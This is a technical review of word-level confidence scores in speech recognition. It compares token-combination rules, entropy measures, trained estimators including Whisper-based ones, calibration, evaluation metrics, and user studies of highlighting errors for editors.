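Suppose a recogniser outputs "Canterbury" as three tokens, "Can", "ter" and "bury", with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The last column of the table shows the result with the probabilities in reverse order.

| Rule | Word score | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log probabilities, converted back (product) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 |
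| Mean of log probabilities, converted back | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last token | 0.40 | 0.95 |

An editor that flags words below 0.70 would flag this one under the product or the minimum, but not under the mean of probabilities.

The product of the token probabilities has the clearest meaning, because it is the network's probability for that sequence of tokens, given the audio and the text so far. It can still underestimate the word's probability, because many words can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "morning", which can be "mor" and "ning" or "morn" and "ing". If each split had a probability of 0.45, the word's probability would be 0.90, but the product for the emitted split would be 0.45. A lattice with several copies of a word divides the word's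 posterior among them in the same way.

The last-token rule makes little sense for raw probabilities because it ignores a low-probability first token. Qiu and colleagues use it with a trained estimator, which can take the earlier tokens into account when it scores the last one.

The mean does not account for the number of tokens in a word. If every token scores 0.99, a one-token word and a seven-token word both have a mean of 0.99, but their products are 0.99 and 0.93. In one of Laptev and Ginsburg's recognisers, longer words were wrong more often, with an error rate of 5.5% for words of more than six tokens and 1.1% for words of one or two.

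### Four test sets, two features and three rules

Oneață and colleagues tested these choices with a pretrained recogniser from the open-source toolkit ESPnet. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. They tested it on two other sets from LibriSpeech, one clean and one harder, as well as on TED talks and Common Voice, in which volunteers read short texts aloud. They computed two features for each token, the log of the highest token probability and the negative entropy, and combined each feature into a word score by taking its sum, minimum or mean over the word's tokens.

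The figures below are error-side average precision, out of 100. Random scores would reach at most about the word error rate, which is in the column heading.

| Feature and rule | LibriSpeech clean (2.7%) | LibriSpeech other (6.0%) | TED (13.3%) | Common Voice (28.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, sum | 21.55 | 29.99 | 39.97 | 48.98 |
| Log probability, minimum | 21.85 | 28.64 | 39.74 | 46.79 |
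| Log probability, mean | 20.12 | 26.72 | 38.74 | 44.51 |
| Entropy, sum | 17.31 | 26.37 | 34.96 | 47.71 |
| Entropy, minimum | 19.94 | 26.75 | 37.55 | 45.51 |
| Entropy, mean | 17.55 | 24.26 | 36.28 | 42.64 |

The mean came last in six of the eight comparisons. Across all the study's measures, it was significantly worse than the sum and the minimum, which did not differ significantly from each other. Oneață and colleagues attribute this to word length, since longer words were more often wrong. The differences between rules can be small, though. On the TED talks, the three rules for log probability are within 1.3 points of one another.

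They then tried to improve the token probabilities on the TED talks with temperature scaling, dropout, and both together. For temperature scaling, they used transcribed talks to learn $\tau$ and two numbers that convert the word score into a probability of being correct. For dropout, they ran the network 64 times, each time switching off a random part of it, and averaged the probabilities. Temperature scaling raised the result for summed entropy from 34.96 to 42.16, and adding dropout raised it to 43.59, the best result. Dropout alone lowered the summed entropy result to 33.14. Summed log probability started higher but gained less, rising from 39.97 to 40.92 with temperature scaling and to 42.99 with both.

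The third method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Four networks together reached 30.89 with summed entropy, up from an average of 28.58 for one alone. With temperature scaling, the four reached 34.57. The original network reached 42.16 with temperature scaling, but this isn't a fair test of ensembles because the four networks had trained for only 10 passes through the data instead of 120, and their word error rate on clean audiobooks was about twice as high.

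### Giving more weight to unlikely tokens

Laptev and Ginsburg wanted scores that need no training. They used two recognisers, both trained on LibriSpeech. One was a CTC model, which gives a token distribution for each short stretch of audio that doesn't depend on the tokens already emitted. The other was a transducer, whose distributions do depend on them. Both recognisers emitted the most probable token at every step.

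To get a score between 0 and 1 from an entropy $H$, they used

$$F = \frac{e^{-H}-e^{-H_{\max}}}{1-e^{-H_{\max}}}$$

where $H_{\max}$ is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely. The table gives their results for the CTC model. The first two columns show the area under a curve for detecting wrong words, which is comparable to error-side average precision. The last is a test on recordings of pure noise.

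| Score and rule | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | Noise words rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, product | 14.60 | 32.41 | 36.79% |
| Ordinary entropy, product | 18.95 | 37.46 | 40.49% |
| Tsallis entropy, mean | 36.50 | 45.18 | 33.39% |
| Tsallis entropy, minimum | 30.82 | 47.01 | 37.72% |

Tsallis entropy with $\alpha = 1/3$ and the minimum rule did about twice as well as probability on clean speech, and about 1.5 times as well on the harder set. Laptev and Ginsburg report gains of up to four times for the transducer. With the CTC model, the mean did best on clean speech, so its poor results in the other study don't apply to every feature. With the transducer, however, the mean reached only 19.86 on clean speech while the minimum reached 37.49, so Laptev and Ginsburg recommend the minimum.

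These scores detect errors well but are not probabilities that a word is correct. On the harder set, the transducer's Tsallis scores had a normalised cross-entropy of −2.22 and an expected calibration error of 29%. Replacing the formula above with $1 - H/H_{\max}$ reduced the calibration error to 3% and left the detection results unchanged, because both formulas rank the words in the same order. But it squeezed the scores into a narrow range, which makes a threshold harder to set.

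In the noise test, every word the model outputs is an error. The CTC model produced 0.40 words per second, or about 24 a minute. Laptev and Ginsburg set the threshold to reject 5% of the correct words in ordinary speech. With the recommended score, the model rejected 38% of the noise words, leaving about 15 a minute. With plain probability it rejected 37%, so for this model the recommended score's large advantage on speech almost disappeared on noise.

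### Probability or entropy?

Oneață and colleagues found probability better than entropy in almost every comparison, while Laptev and Ginsburg found the reverse. The rules for combining tokens can't be the main reason for this disagreement. Multiplying values close to $e^{-H}$ ranks words almost exactly as adding up the entropies $H$ does, so both studies tested nearly the same pair of scores.

Label smoothing is a likelier explanation. ESPnet's settings for a later LibriSpeech recogniser include smoothing of 0.1, and Oneață and colleagues' model may have had something similar. With 5,000 tokens, a network that matches its smoothed target perfectly gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and spreads 0.1 over the other 4,999. The entropy is then 1.18, even though the token is not really in doubt, and a three-token word adds up to 3.53. A one-token word split evenly between two candidates,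 at 0.45 each, has an entropy of only 1.80, so summed entropy wrongly ranks the three-token word as more doubtful. Multiplying the token probabilities ranks them correctly, with 0.73 for the three-token word and 0.45 for the one-token word.

A temperature of 0.5 removes almost all of the background. The entropy of the three-token word falls to nearly 0, and that of the doubtful word falls to 0.69. This would explain the large effect of temperature scaling on summed entropy. Oneață and colleagues say that entropy penalised long words too heavily until they scaled it. After scaling, entropy beat probability on the TED talks under all three rules, so the studies disagree only about unscaled entropy.

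Laptev and Ginsburg describe their recognisers as overconfident. When the top probability is close to 1 for right and wrong words alike, the small probabilities of lower-ranked candidates may be the best evidence of an error, and Tsallis entropy amplifies them. The studies also differ in vocabulary size and search method, and neither isolates the cause. A developer choosing a score would need to test it on the recogniser in use.

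### The limit for lower-ranked tokens

Sort the token probabilities at one step from highest to lowest, and call the $r$-th one $p_{(r)}$. The first $r$ values are all at least as large as $p_{(r)}$, and together they can't exceed 1:

$$r\,p_{(r)} \le p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(r)} \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{(r)} \le \frac{1}{r}$$

A second-ranked token can have a probability of at most 0.50, and a third-ranked one at most 0.33. Jia and Van hamme state this bound and add that the actual value is usually well below it. The bound holds for any softmax, including a language model's.

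Beam search, which keeps several partial hypotheses and compares their total scores, often emits tokens that were not ranked first. Suppose "sheep" has probability 0.55 and "ship" 0.45, but the best next word has only 0.40 after "sheep" and 0.90 after "ship". Multiplying these gives totals of 0.22 and 0.41, so the recogniser writes "ship". The word's confidence score is still 0.45, however well the rest of the sentence supports it. Temperature scaling can't raise this score above 0.50, because it preserves the ranking. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce the score to 0.40.

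Many recognisers also add scores from other models during the search. *A Comparative Study on Transformer vs RNN in Speech Applications* (Karita, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an ESPnet design whose total score combines the decoder, a CTC model and a separate language model. The decoder's probability is then only part of the score used to choose a token. When Li, Qiu and colleagues added a language model, the word error rate on clean speech fell from 7.5% to 6.8%, but the normalised cross-entropy of the softmax scores fell from 0.269 to 0.103, even after recalibration.

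Oneață and colleagues used the highest probability at each step, which avoids the bound but can produce the opposite error. If the decoder gives "sheep" 0.90 and "ship" 0.08, and the language model changes the choice to "ship", then "ship" gets a score of 0.90, which is the decoder's probability for "sheep".

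## What does a trained estimator add?

No single number from a recogniser contains all the evidence about a word. In the last example, "ship" scored 0.90 although the decoder ranked "sheep" far above it, and that low rank would have been a useful warning. A trained estimator combines several such clues and learns from transcribed speech how much weight to give each one.

### Predictors in the 1990s

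Gillick and colleagues used five predictors for each word: its duration, its language model score, the gap between its acoustic score and the best possible one, the number of states active in the search at that moment, and the share of the 100 best hypotheses that have the word in the same position. They combined these in a generalised linear model, which adds up the weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability $p$. One version used the log odds:

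$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_5x_5$$

They chose $a$ and the weights $b$ to maximize the probability of the correct-or-wrong labels in a transcribed set. For sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, the weight on the share of hypotheses was 4.9. If the other predictors are equal, a word that appears in all 100 hypotheses therefore has log odds 2.45 higher than a word that appears in 50, so its odds of being right are about 12 times as high.

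This predictor was the most informative on three of the four corpora, judging by the ratio of each weight to its standard error. On Spanish telephone calls, the acoustic gap was slightly more informative. Gillick and colleagues report the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual outcomes. On the newspaper sentences, it was 0.766, compared with 0.688 for always stating the average accuracy. On Switchboard, it was 0.585, compared with 0.526. These figures correspond to a normalised cross-entropy of about 0.29 and 0.17. The scores were more useful for comparing speakers. Within each corpus, a speaker's average confidence correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of words the recogniser got right.

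Weintraub and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 50 units, and trained it on about 20,500 words from Switchboard. Its 13 inputs were five acoustic scores, four language model features, three posteriors from the N-best list and the number of sounds in the word. Two of the language model features recorded back-off, which happens when a three-word sequence never occurred in the language model's training text and the model falls back on shorter sequences. Back-off means that the recogniser's output contains an unusual combination of words.

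Almost half the words in the test set were wrong, so accepting every word gave a tagging error of 48.9%. The best single feature, an N-best posterior, reduced it to 31.4%, and the network reduced it to 27.7%. Without that feature, the network still reached 29.6%, so the other twelve features together did better than the best one alone. The number of sounds was a poor predictor on its own, at 45.8%, but leaving it out raised the network's error by 0.45 percentage points. Leaving out the best acoustic score, which reached 34.7% on its own, raised the error by only 0.17 points, presumably because four similar scores remained. But the test set had only 2,400 words, so a difference of 0.45 points is about 11 words.

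Combining features doesn't always help. Other researchers reported that combining several lattice measures by linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the weighted sum that best separates right words from wrong ones, did not beat the best posterior alone. Kemp and Schaaf, in *Estimating Confidence Using Word Lattices*, got a gain with the same technique on spontaneous German conversations:

| Features | Tagging error |
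|---|---|
| None (accept every word) | 14.7% |
| Lattice posterior | 12.0% |
| All lattice features | 11.1% |
| 11 features from outside the lattice | 12.7% |
| All 18 features | 10.0% |

The features from outside the lattice, which included back-off, word length and speaking rate, did worse than the posterior when used alone, but adding them to the lattice features reduced the error by another 1.1 points. Measures from the same lattice tend to fail together. If the search has dropped every competitor of a wrong word, the posterior is high and the number of competitors is low, but a rare word sequence can still be a warning. Kemp and Schaaf reduced the error further, to 9.4%, with a neural network that also received the features of the neighbouring words.

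Williams and Renals object in *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates* that a combined score hides why a word scored low. Their recogniser used a neural network to give each phone, or speech sound, a probability in every short window of audio. They averaged the log of this probability over each phone and then over the word, so the highest possible score is 0. In one recording, the speaker pronounced "funds" without the "d". The recogniser identified the word correctly, but its dictionary listed the pronunciation with a "d", so the word scored only −1.53. In another, the speaker said "Bedouin", which was not in the vocabulary. The recogniser wrote "better one", which scored −1.35.

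A threshold on the word scores would reject the right word before the wrong one, but the phone scores locate the problem in both cases. The two segments of the missing "d" scored −3.67 and −4.56, and one vowel in "better one" scored −5.67, while all the other phones in both words were above −2. Removing the "d" from the dictionary entry raised "funds" to −0.16. The phone probabilities detected errors less well than a simple count of competing hypotheses, with ROC areas of 0.69 compared with 0.78 on read business news and 0.75 compared with 0.77 on broadcast news. On broadcast news, however, rejecting the 10% of words with the lowest phone scores reduced tagging error by 11.6% relative to accepting every word, more than the count did. Williams and Renals suggest that the count did worse there because it also depends on the language model, which fits spontaneous speech less well. On the business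 news, neither score gave a lower tagging error than accepting every word.

### Calibration as a last step

Yu, Li and Deng (2011) treated calibration as a separate last step that corrects the scores a system has already produced. The simplest corrections, such as Evermann and Woodland's decision tree or a piecewise linear mapping, need only the scores and a set of transcribed recordings. In the example for the tree, a score of 0.70 became 0.50 and 0.95 became 0.85. The piecewise linear mapping joins these two points with a straight line, so 0.825 becomes 0.675.

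Li, Qiu and colleagues fitted such a mapping to the softmax scores of their end-to-end recogniser. On clean audiobooks, the normalised cross-entropy of the word scores rose from −0.180 to 0.269. As with the tree, the ranking of the words by confidence didn't change. Better error detection requires new information about each word, which the mapping doesn't have.

### Inside a modern estimator

*Improving ASR Confidence Scores for Alexa Using Acoustic and Hypothesis Embeddings* adds embeddings of the audio and the hypothesis to a classifier that used 13 features per word, taken from a confusion network. The embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute. This design is a step between older estimators and the current ones for end-to-end recognisers, which rely mainly on such learned features.

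For each token, the estimator of Li, Qiu and colleagues takes the decoder's internal state, a summary of the audio the decoder was attending to, and an embedding of the emitted token. A single layer of 256 units combines these inputs, and a sigmoid converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The estimator adds 0.4% to the recogniser's 184 million parameters. The recogniser's parameters stay fixed while the estimator is trained, so the transcripts don't change.

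The estimator's training labels come from the same alignment used to test scores, with 1 for a correct token and 0 for a substitution or insertion. A recogniser makes few mistakes on the recordings it was trained on, which would leave the estimator few wrong tokens to learn from. Li, Qiu and colleagues therefore masked more of the audio while training the estimator and used the eight best hypotheses for each recording instead of only the first.

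Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, the penalty $H(c,p)$ from the normalised cross-entropy, here with natural logarithms. Suppose 80% of the tokens with a certain pattern of inputs are correct. Scoring them all 0.80 gives an average penalty of 0.50, which is the minimum, while scoring them all 0.95 gives 0.64. Because the estimator trains on the recogniser's mistakes as well as its correct tokens, its training penalises overconfidence in a way that the recogniser's did not.

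The results show why ranking and calibration need separate tests. The middle column below gives the area under the precision-recall curve for correct words.

| Test set and score | Area for correct words | NCE before and after mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, softmax | 0.981 | −0.180, 0.269 |
| Clean, estimator | 0.990 | 0.192, 0.350 |
| Harder, softmax | 0.927 | 0.139, 0.195 |
| Harder, estimator | 0.962 | 0.039, 0.270 |

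On the harder set, the estimator ranked the words better than softmax did, but its normalised cross-entropy was lower than softmax's until the mapping corrected its scores. Adding a language model reduced the estimator's normalised cross-entropy on clean speech only from 0.350 to 0.337, but reduced softmax's by more than half. The estimator received the language model's probability as an extra input. When Li, Qiu and colleagues selected utterances by the estimator's scores, the word error rate fell steadily as the threshold rose, without the jump that softmax had produced.

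Token labels can be wrong even when the recognised word is right. If the reference and the recogniser split a word such as "morning" into different tokens, the alignment marks some of the correct word's tokens as errors, and the estimator learns to assign low confidence to correct output. To fix this, Qiu and colleagues aligned whole words and computed the loss only at each word's last token. They also replaced the simple layers with a transformer, which can attend to the word's earlier tokens and to the audio. Its inputs included the decoder state, the token embedding, the token's log probability and the four highest log probabilities at that step.

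They tested it on Google voice searches and on synthetic speech for map queries with rare names. The table gives error-side average precision.

| Score | Voice searches | Rare names |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.280 | 0.635 |
| Token labels, simple layers | 0.329 | 0.684 |
| Token labels, transformer | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| Word labels, transformer | 0.466 | 0.682 |
| Word labels, eight hypotheses | 0.508 | 0.700 |

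On voice searches, by far the largest gain came with the word labels. On rare names, average precision fell slightly at that step, although the ROC area and the normalised cross-entropy both rose. The estimator in the last row also took eight hypotheses from the recogniser's search as input, so it could use the number of them that contained the word. The same design with only one hypothesis scored 0.474 on voice searches, so most of the last gain came from the additional hypotheses.

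Qiu and colleagues also removed all the log probabilities from the inputs to the word-label version. Average precision on voice searches fell from 0.466 to 0.435, still well above the 0.280 of softmax. Most of the useful information was therefore in the decoder state, the token and the audio.

The scores were good enough to choose between two recognisers. The one on the phone had a word error rate of 5.2% on voice searches and 17.9% on queries with rare names. The one on a server had rates of 6.4% and 9.7%. Qiu and colleagues averaged the word scores in each utterance and sent any utterance with an average below 0.85 to the server. This kept 87% of the voice searches on the phone, but only 53% of the queries with rare names. The combined system had an error rate of 5.2% on voice searches and 9.6% on rare names.

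Jia and Van hamme returned to a few hand-picked predictors because decoder states differ between types of recogniser. Their estimator receives eight numbers for each token: its score, its rank, the four highest scores at that step, the total score of the tokens before it, and the total score of the tokens after it. In the earlier example where "ship" had 0.45 and "sheep" 0.55, the rest of the sentence strongly supported "ship". From the rank and the later scores, an estimator can learn that a second-ranked token in such a sentence is often right.

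This estimator has 64 hidden units and 641 parameters. The version for words has five inputs and 449 parameters, compared with about 100,000 for a compact version of Qiu and colleagues' design. On clean audiobooks, it reduced the expected calibration error of word scores from 1.67% with softmax to 0.35%, and the error in the worst bin from 17.91% to 8.17%. Uncorrected softmax is a weak baseline, though, because a piecewise linear mapping would also have reduced these errors.

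### A recogniser that scores transcripts

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, turned a whole recogniser into an estimator. Whisper is a speech model that had already trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Its encoder processes the audio, and its decoder computes a hidden state $h_i$ for each token, which the last layer converts into scores for the whole vocabulary. Aggarwal and colleagues copied the model, removed that layer and put in a new one that gives a single number:

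$$c_i = \sigma(w^{\top}h_i + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $w$ and $b$ are the new layer's parameters. The same change turns a language model into a reward model, which scores an answer instead of continuing the text. The copy of Whisper receives the recording and a finished transcript, and computes a score at every token. The score at a word's last token becomes the word's confidence score.

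Whisper-large produced all the transcripts. Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the decoders of a small copy of Whisper (39 million parameters) and a large one, using word labels and binary cross-entropy, and kept the encoders fixed. They trained on about 1,700 hours of English recordings from Common Voice. For comparison, they used the same data to train a standard estimator from scratch, with 96 million parameters and a design based on Qiu and colleagues' work. The softmax score for each word was the lowest probability among its tokens.

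The first table gives error-side average precision on the nine test sets. Random scores would have an average precision of roughly the word error rate or less. Of the nine sets, only Common Voice matches the training data.

| Test set | Word error rate | Softmax | Standard estimator | Small copy | Large copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.558 | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.769 |
| LibriSpeech clean | 2.6% | 0.204 | 0.357 | 0.580 | 0.643 |
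| LibriSpeech other | 5.3% | 0.319 | 0.464 | 0.519 | 0.616 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.1% | 0.220 | 0.279 | 0.345 | 0.423 |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 25.5% | 0.533 | 0.602 | 0.749 | 0.811 |
| Fleurs | 6.3% | 0.297 | 0.370 | 0.364 | 0.404 |
| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 0.380 | 0.397 | 0.530 | 0.613 |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.395 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.649 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.351 | 0.252 | 0.394 | 0.437 |

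The second table gives the ROC areas.

| Test set | Softmax | Standard estimator | Small copy | Large copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech clean | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| LibriSpeech other | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| Fleurs | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
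| French audiobooks | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Italian audiobooks | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

The large copy did best on every set and every measure. After calibration, its normalised cross-entropy ranged from 0.226 on VoxPopuli to 0.541 on Common Voice, while softmax's ranged from 0.057 to 0.313.

The standard estimator did not consistently outperform softmax in Aggarwal and colleagues' results, although they write that it did. Its ROC area was lower on five of the nine sets: VoxPopuli, Fleurs and the French, Italian and Portuguese audiobooks. Its average precision was also lower on Italian and Portuguese, but higher on the other three. Average precision depends mostly on the words with the lowest scores, while ROC area counts every pair of a right and a wrong word equally. On those three sets, the estimator apparently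 put more real errors at the very bottom of the ranking but sorted the remaining words less well, so an editor that flags only a few words would still benefit.

According to the paper's abstract, the small copy outperforms the standard estimator on all eight sets that differ from the training data. On Italian, however, it did worse on every measure.

Whisper's decoder normally attends only to tokens up to the current one. An estimator has the finished transcript, so Aggarwal and colleagues tried letting each token attend to later ones too. This lowered average precision over the six English sets from 0.611 to 0.529 for the large copy and from 0.531 to 0.433 for the small one. The gap narrowed during training, so the drop probably occurred because the decoder had been pretrained without access to later tokens. Longer training might have closed the gap.

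Aggarwal and colleagues also used the copies, without further training, to score a commercial recogniser's transcripts of the harder LibriSpeech set. The small copy had an average precision of 0.429 and the large copy 0.747, compared with 0.510 for the commercial system's own confidence scores. The large copy's ROC area was 0.938, compared with 0.920 on Whisper's transcripts of the same recordings. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a copy of Whisper tends to misrecognise the same sounds as Whisper, so it can detect another recogniser's errors more easily.

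### Features, size or pretraining?

More features clearly helped when they brought new evidence. In the 1990s, word length and back-off improved on the lattice measures, and extra hypotheses later improved Qiu and colleagues' transformer. Features that repeated information the estimator already had, such as a fifth acoustic score, added little.

Adding parameters alone helped little. In Qiu and colleagues' study, replacing simple layers with a transformer raised the result on voice searches only from 0.329 to 0.347, a much smaller gain than switching to word labels gave. In Aggarwal and colleagues' study, the standard estimator had more than twice as many parameters as the small copy of Whisper. The two scored about the same on Common Voice, but on the other five English sets the standard estimator averaged 0.41 and the small copy 0.51.

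Aggarwal and colleagues credit Whisper's pretraining for this difference. That is the most plausible explanation, since a model trained on many kinds of speech can compare the transcript with the audio in conditions missing from the estimator's training data. However, the two estimators also differ in their inputs and architecture, and the study did not isolate the effect of pretraining by testing a version of Whisper without it.

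Size did matter once the estimator was pretrained. The large version beat the small one on all nine sets, and on Italian its average precision was 0.649, compared with 0.337 for the small one, although both had been fine-tuned only on English. The large version is also slower and needs far more memory, so Aggarwal and colleagues suggest using it where speed matters less, such as in choosing which recordings to transcribe by hand.

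## How well did confidence scores find the wrong words?

On the LibriSpeech audiobooks, the large version of Whisper gave a random correct word a higher confidence score than a random wrong one 92% of the time. That is a good ranking, but an editor also needs most of the flagged words to be wrong, which depends on how common errors are.

Take 10,000 recognised words and a detector that flags 80% of the wrong words and 10% of the correct ones.

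| Share of words wrong | Wrong words flagged | Correct words flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 67% |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but when there are fewer errors to find, false alarms make up more of its flags. To reach even 50% precision in the last row while still catching 80 errors, it could flag only 80 of the 9,900 correct words, or 0.8%. A better recogniser therefore needs a much better detector to keep the flags as trustworthy as before.

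The ROC area doesn't show any of this, because it compares a random wrong word with a random correct word, regardless of how many there are of each. If the scores of correct and wrong words follow two bell curves of equal width, this detector has a ROC area of 0.93 in every row. *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2021) reports ROC areas of about 0.93 for word scores on Google voice searches, where the recogniser had a word error rate of 6.4%, but the error-side average precision was only 0.45 to 0.49.

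*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends the ROC area for the same property. If two datasets differ only in how common each class is, the same classifier can get very different accuracy and F1 scores on them, while its ROC area stays the same. This makes the ROC area useful for judging how well scores separate right words from wrong ones, but an editor can't use it to work out how many of the underlined words need fixing.

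Comparing different recognisers is even harder. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that the error-side precision-recall area can go up simply because a model made more errors. The ROC area avoids that problem, but *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that each model makes its own mistakes, so each detector has a different set of errors to find.

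Suppose a recogniser gets 100 of 1,000 words wrong. It gives a low score to 100 words, of which 60 are wrong, and a high score to the other 900, of which 40 are wrong. Its developers then fix 30 of the low-scoring errors without changing any scores. Precision falls from 60% to 30% and the ROC area from 0.78 to 0.68, even though the transcript has improved and the number of high-scoring errors is still 40. A fair comparison of two scoring methods therefore has to use the same transcripts.

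### Underlining words for an editor

Kuhn and colleagues tested the confidence scores of nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. The 810 transcripts gave 394,348 aligned word pairs, and the researchers left out the 7,489 that were deletions. For each transcript, they used the threshold with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The table gives the averages for each system.

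| System | Word error rate | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
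| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64. If both are 0.5 and a transcript has 30 wrong words, an editor sees 30 underlined words. Fifteen of them are errors, and the other 15 errors are not underlined.

Even these figures overstate how well the scores work in practice, because finding the best threshold for a transcript requires the correct text. The best threshold also varied a lot between transcripts (for Whisper, the mean was 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.22), so an editor using one fixed threshold would get worse results.

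Underlining words at random would give a precision no higher than the word error rate. Speechmatics' precision of 0.49 was about ten times its word error rate, while Google's 0.41 was less than twice its own. The Speechmatics scores therefore carried far more information about which words were wrong, even though the two precisions were similar.

Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts with word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%. Each person worked once without underlining, once with a balanced threshold that underlined about 4% of the words, and once with a threshold of 0.99 that underlined 13% to 21%. They corrected the text while the recording played and could not replay it.

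The corrections reduced the word error rate by 47% without underlining, 48% with the balanced threshold and 45% with the high one. These differences were not statistically significant. With the balanced threshold, the odds that someone changed a word were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined, but people didn't fix more errors overall, perhaps because they paid less attention to words that weren't underlined. With the high threshold, more than half the underlined words must have been correct, and underlining no longer had a significant effect on which words people changed. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, 10 found it irritating and 7 said they ignored it after a while.

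The trial was small and could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, and people who can replay the audio might make better use of the underlining. But the trial used a clean, familiar kind of recording and thresholds suited to the transcripts, so the conditions were fairly favourable to the scores.

### Judging whole utterances

The same scores were more useful for comparing transcripts than for finding wrong words. In Kuhn and colleagues' data, the correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its word error rate was between −0.42 and −0.88, depending on the system. The correlation between a word's score and its correctness was only 0.27 to 0.54. Averaging over several hundred words removes much of the noise in the individual scores.

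Errors are also more common at the sentence level. If 5% of words are wrong and errors are independent, 40% of ten-word sentences contain at least one error. A detector that flags 80% of the faulty sentences and 10% of the correct ones has a precision of 84%, compared with 30% for the same rates on single words. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of faulty sentences, but the advantage is still large.

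Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested whether confidence scores could help people who can't look at a screen notice errors. Their 48 participants read short phrases aloud, heard a synthetic voice read Google's transcript back once, and said whether it contained an error. They were right 85% of the time when the voice slowed down only for transcripts with a confidence below 0.93, compared with 80% when it always spoke at normal speed, 76% when it always spoke slowly, and 79% when a beep signaled a low-confidence transcript.

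Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant, so the study shows that selective slowing worked better than constant slowing, but not that it worked better than normal playback. Selective slowing also took less time than constant slowing, at 4.9 seconds per phrase instead of 5.4. Across all four conditions, participants found the exact location of only 49% of the errors.

A recogniser can also use confidence to choose between its own hypotheses. Qiu and colleagues took the four best hypotheses for each recording and selected the one with the highest average word confidence. In their best version, this reduced the word error rate from 6.4% to 6.1% on voice searches and from 14.0% to 13.6% on map queries with rare names. They didn't need to set a threshold because they used the scores only to rank the four hypotheses.

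### Words the recogniser left out

Because deleted words have no score, a transcript can have high scores throughout and still lack much of what the speaker said.

How much missing words matter depends on the recordings. *RED-ACE* (2022), a method for highlighting errors, does not cover a missing word whose neighbours are all correct, because there is nothing to highlight. These cases affected only 0.37% of words on clean speech. Missing words are a bigger problem on television. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used Whisper pipeline on 60 hours of programmes and counted 29 deletions, 22 substitutions and 19 insertions per 1,000 spoken words. Even perfect word scores would miss the deletions, which made up 41% of those errors. The paper's own captioning system, which rechecks audio that a first speech detector rejected, reduced deletions to 19 per 1,000, but they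 were still its most common error.

One way to find missing words is to score the gaps between words. In *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network that processes the transcript in both directions. For each word, it predicts whether the word is correct and whether the recogniser left something out before the next one. A separate output covers the gap before the first word. The inputs include each word's duration, its language model probability and the length of any pause on either side.

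The tests used telephone conversations in Georgian, Tagalog and Swahili, with word error rates between 34% and 39%. The ROC area was 0.83 to 0.85 for detecting wrong words but only 0.73 to 0.74 for detecting missing words in the gaps after a word. For the gap at the start, it was about 0.65 in Georgian and Tagalog and 0.75 in Swahili. If a word is missing from 8% of gaps, then on the bell-curve assumption, a detector with a ROC area of 0.74 that catches half of the missing words would be right about only one in five of the gaps it flags.

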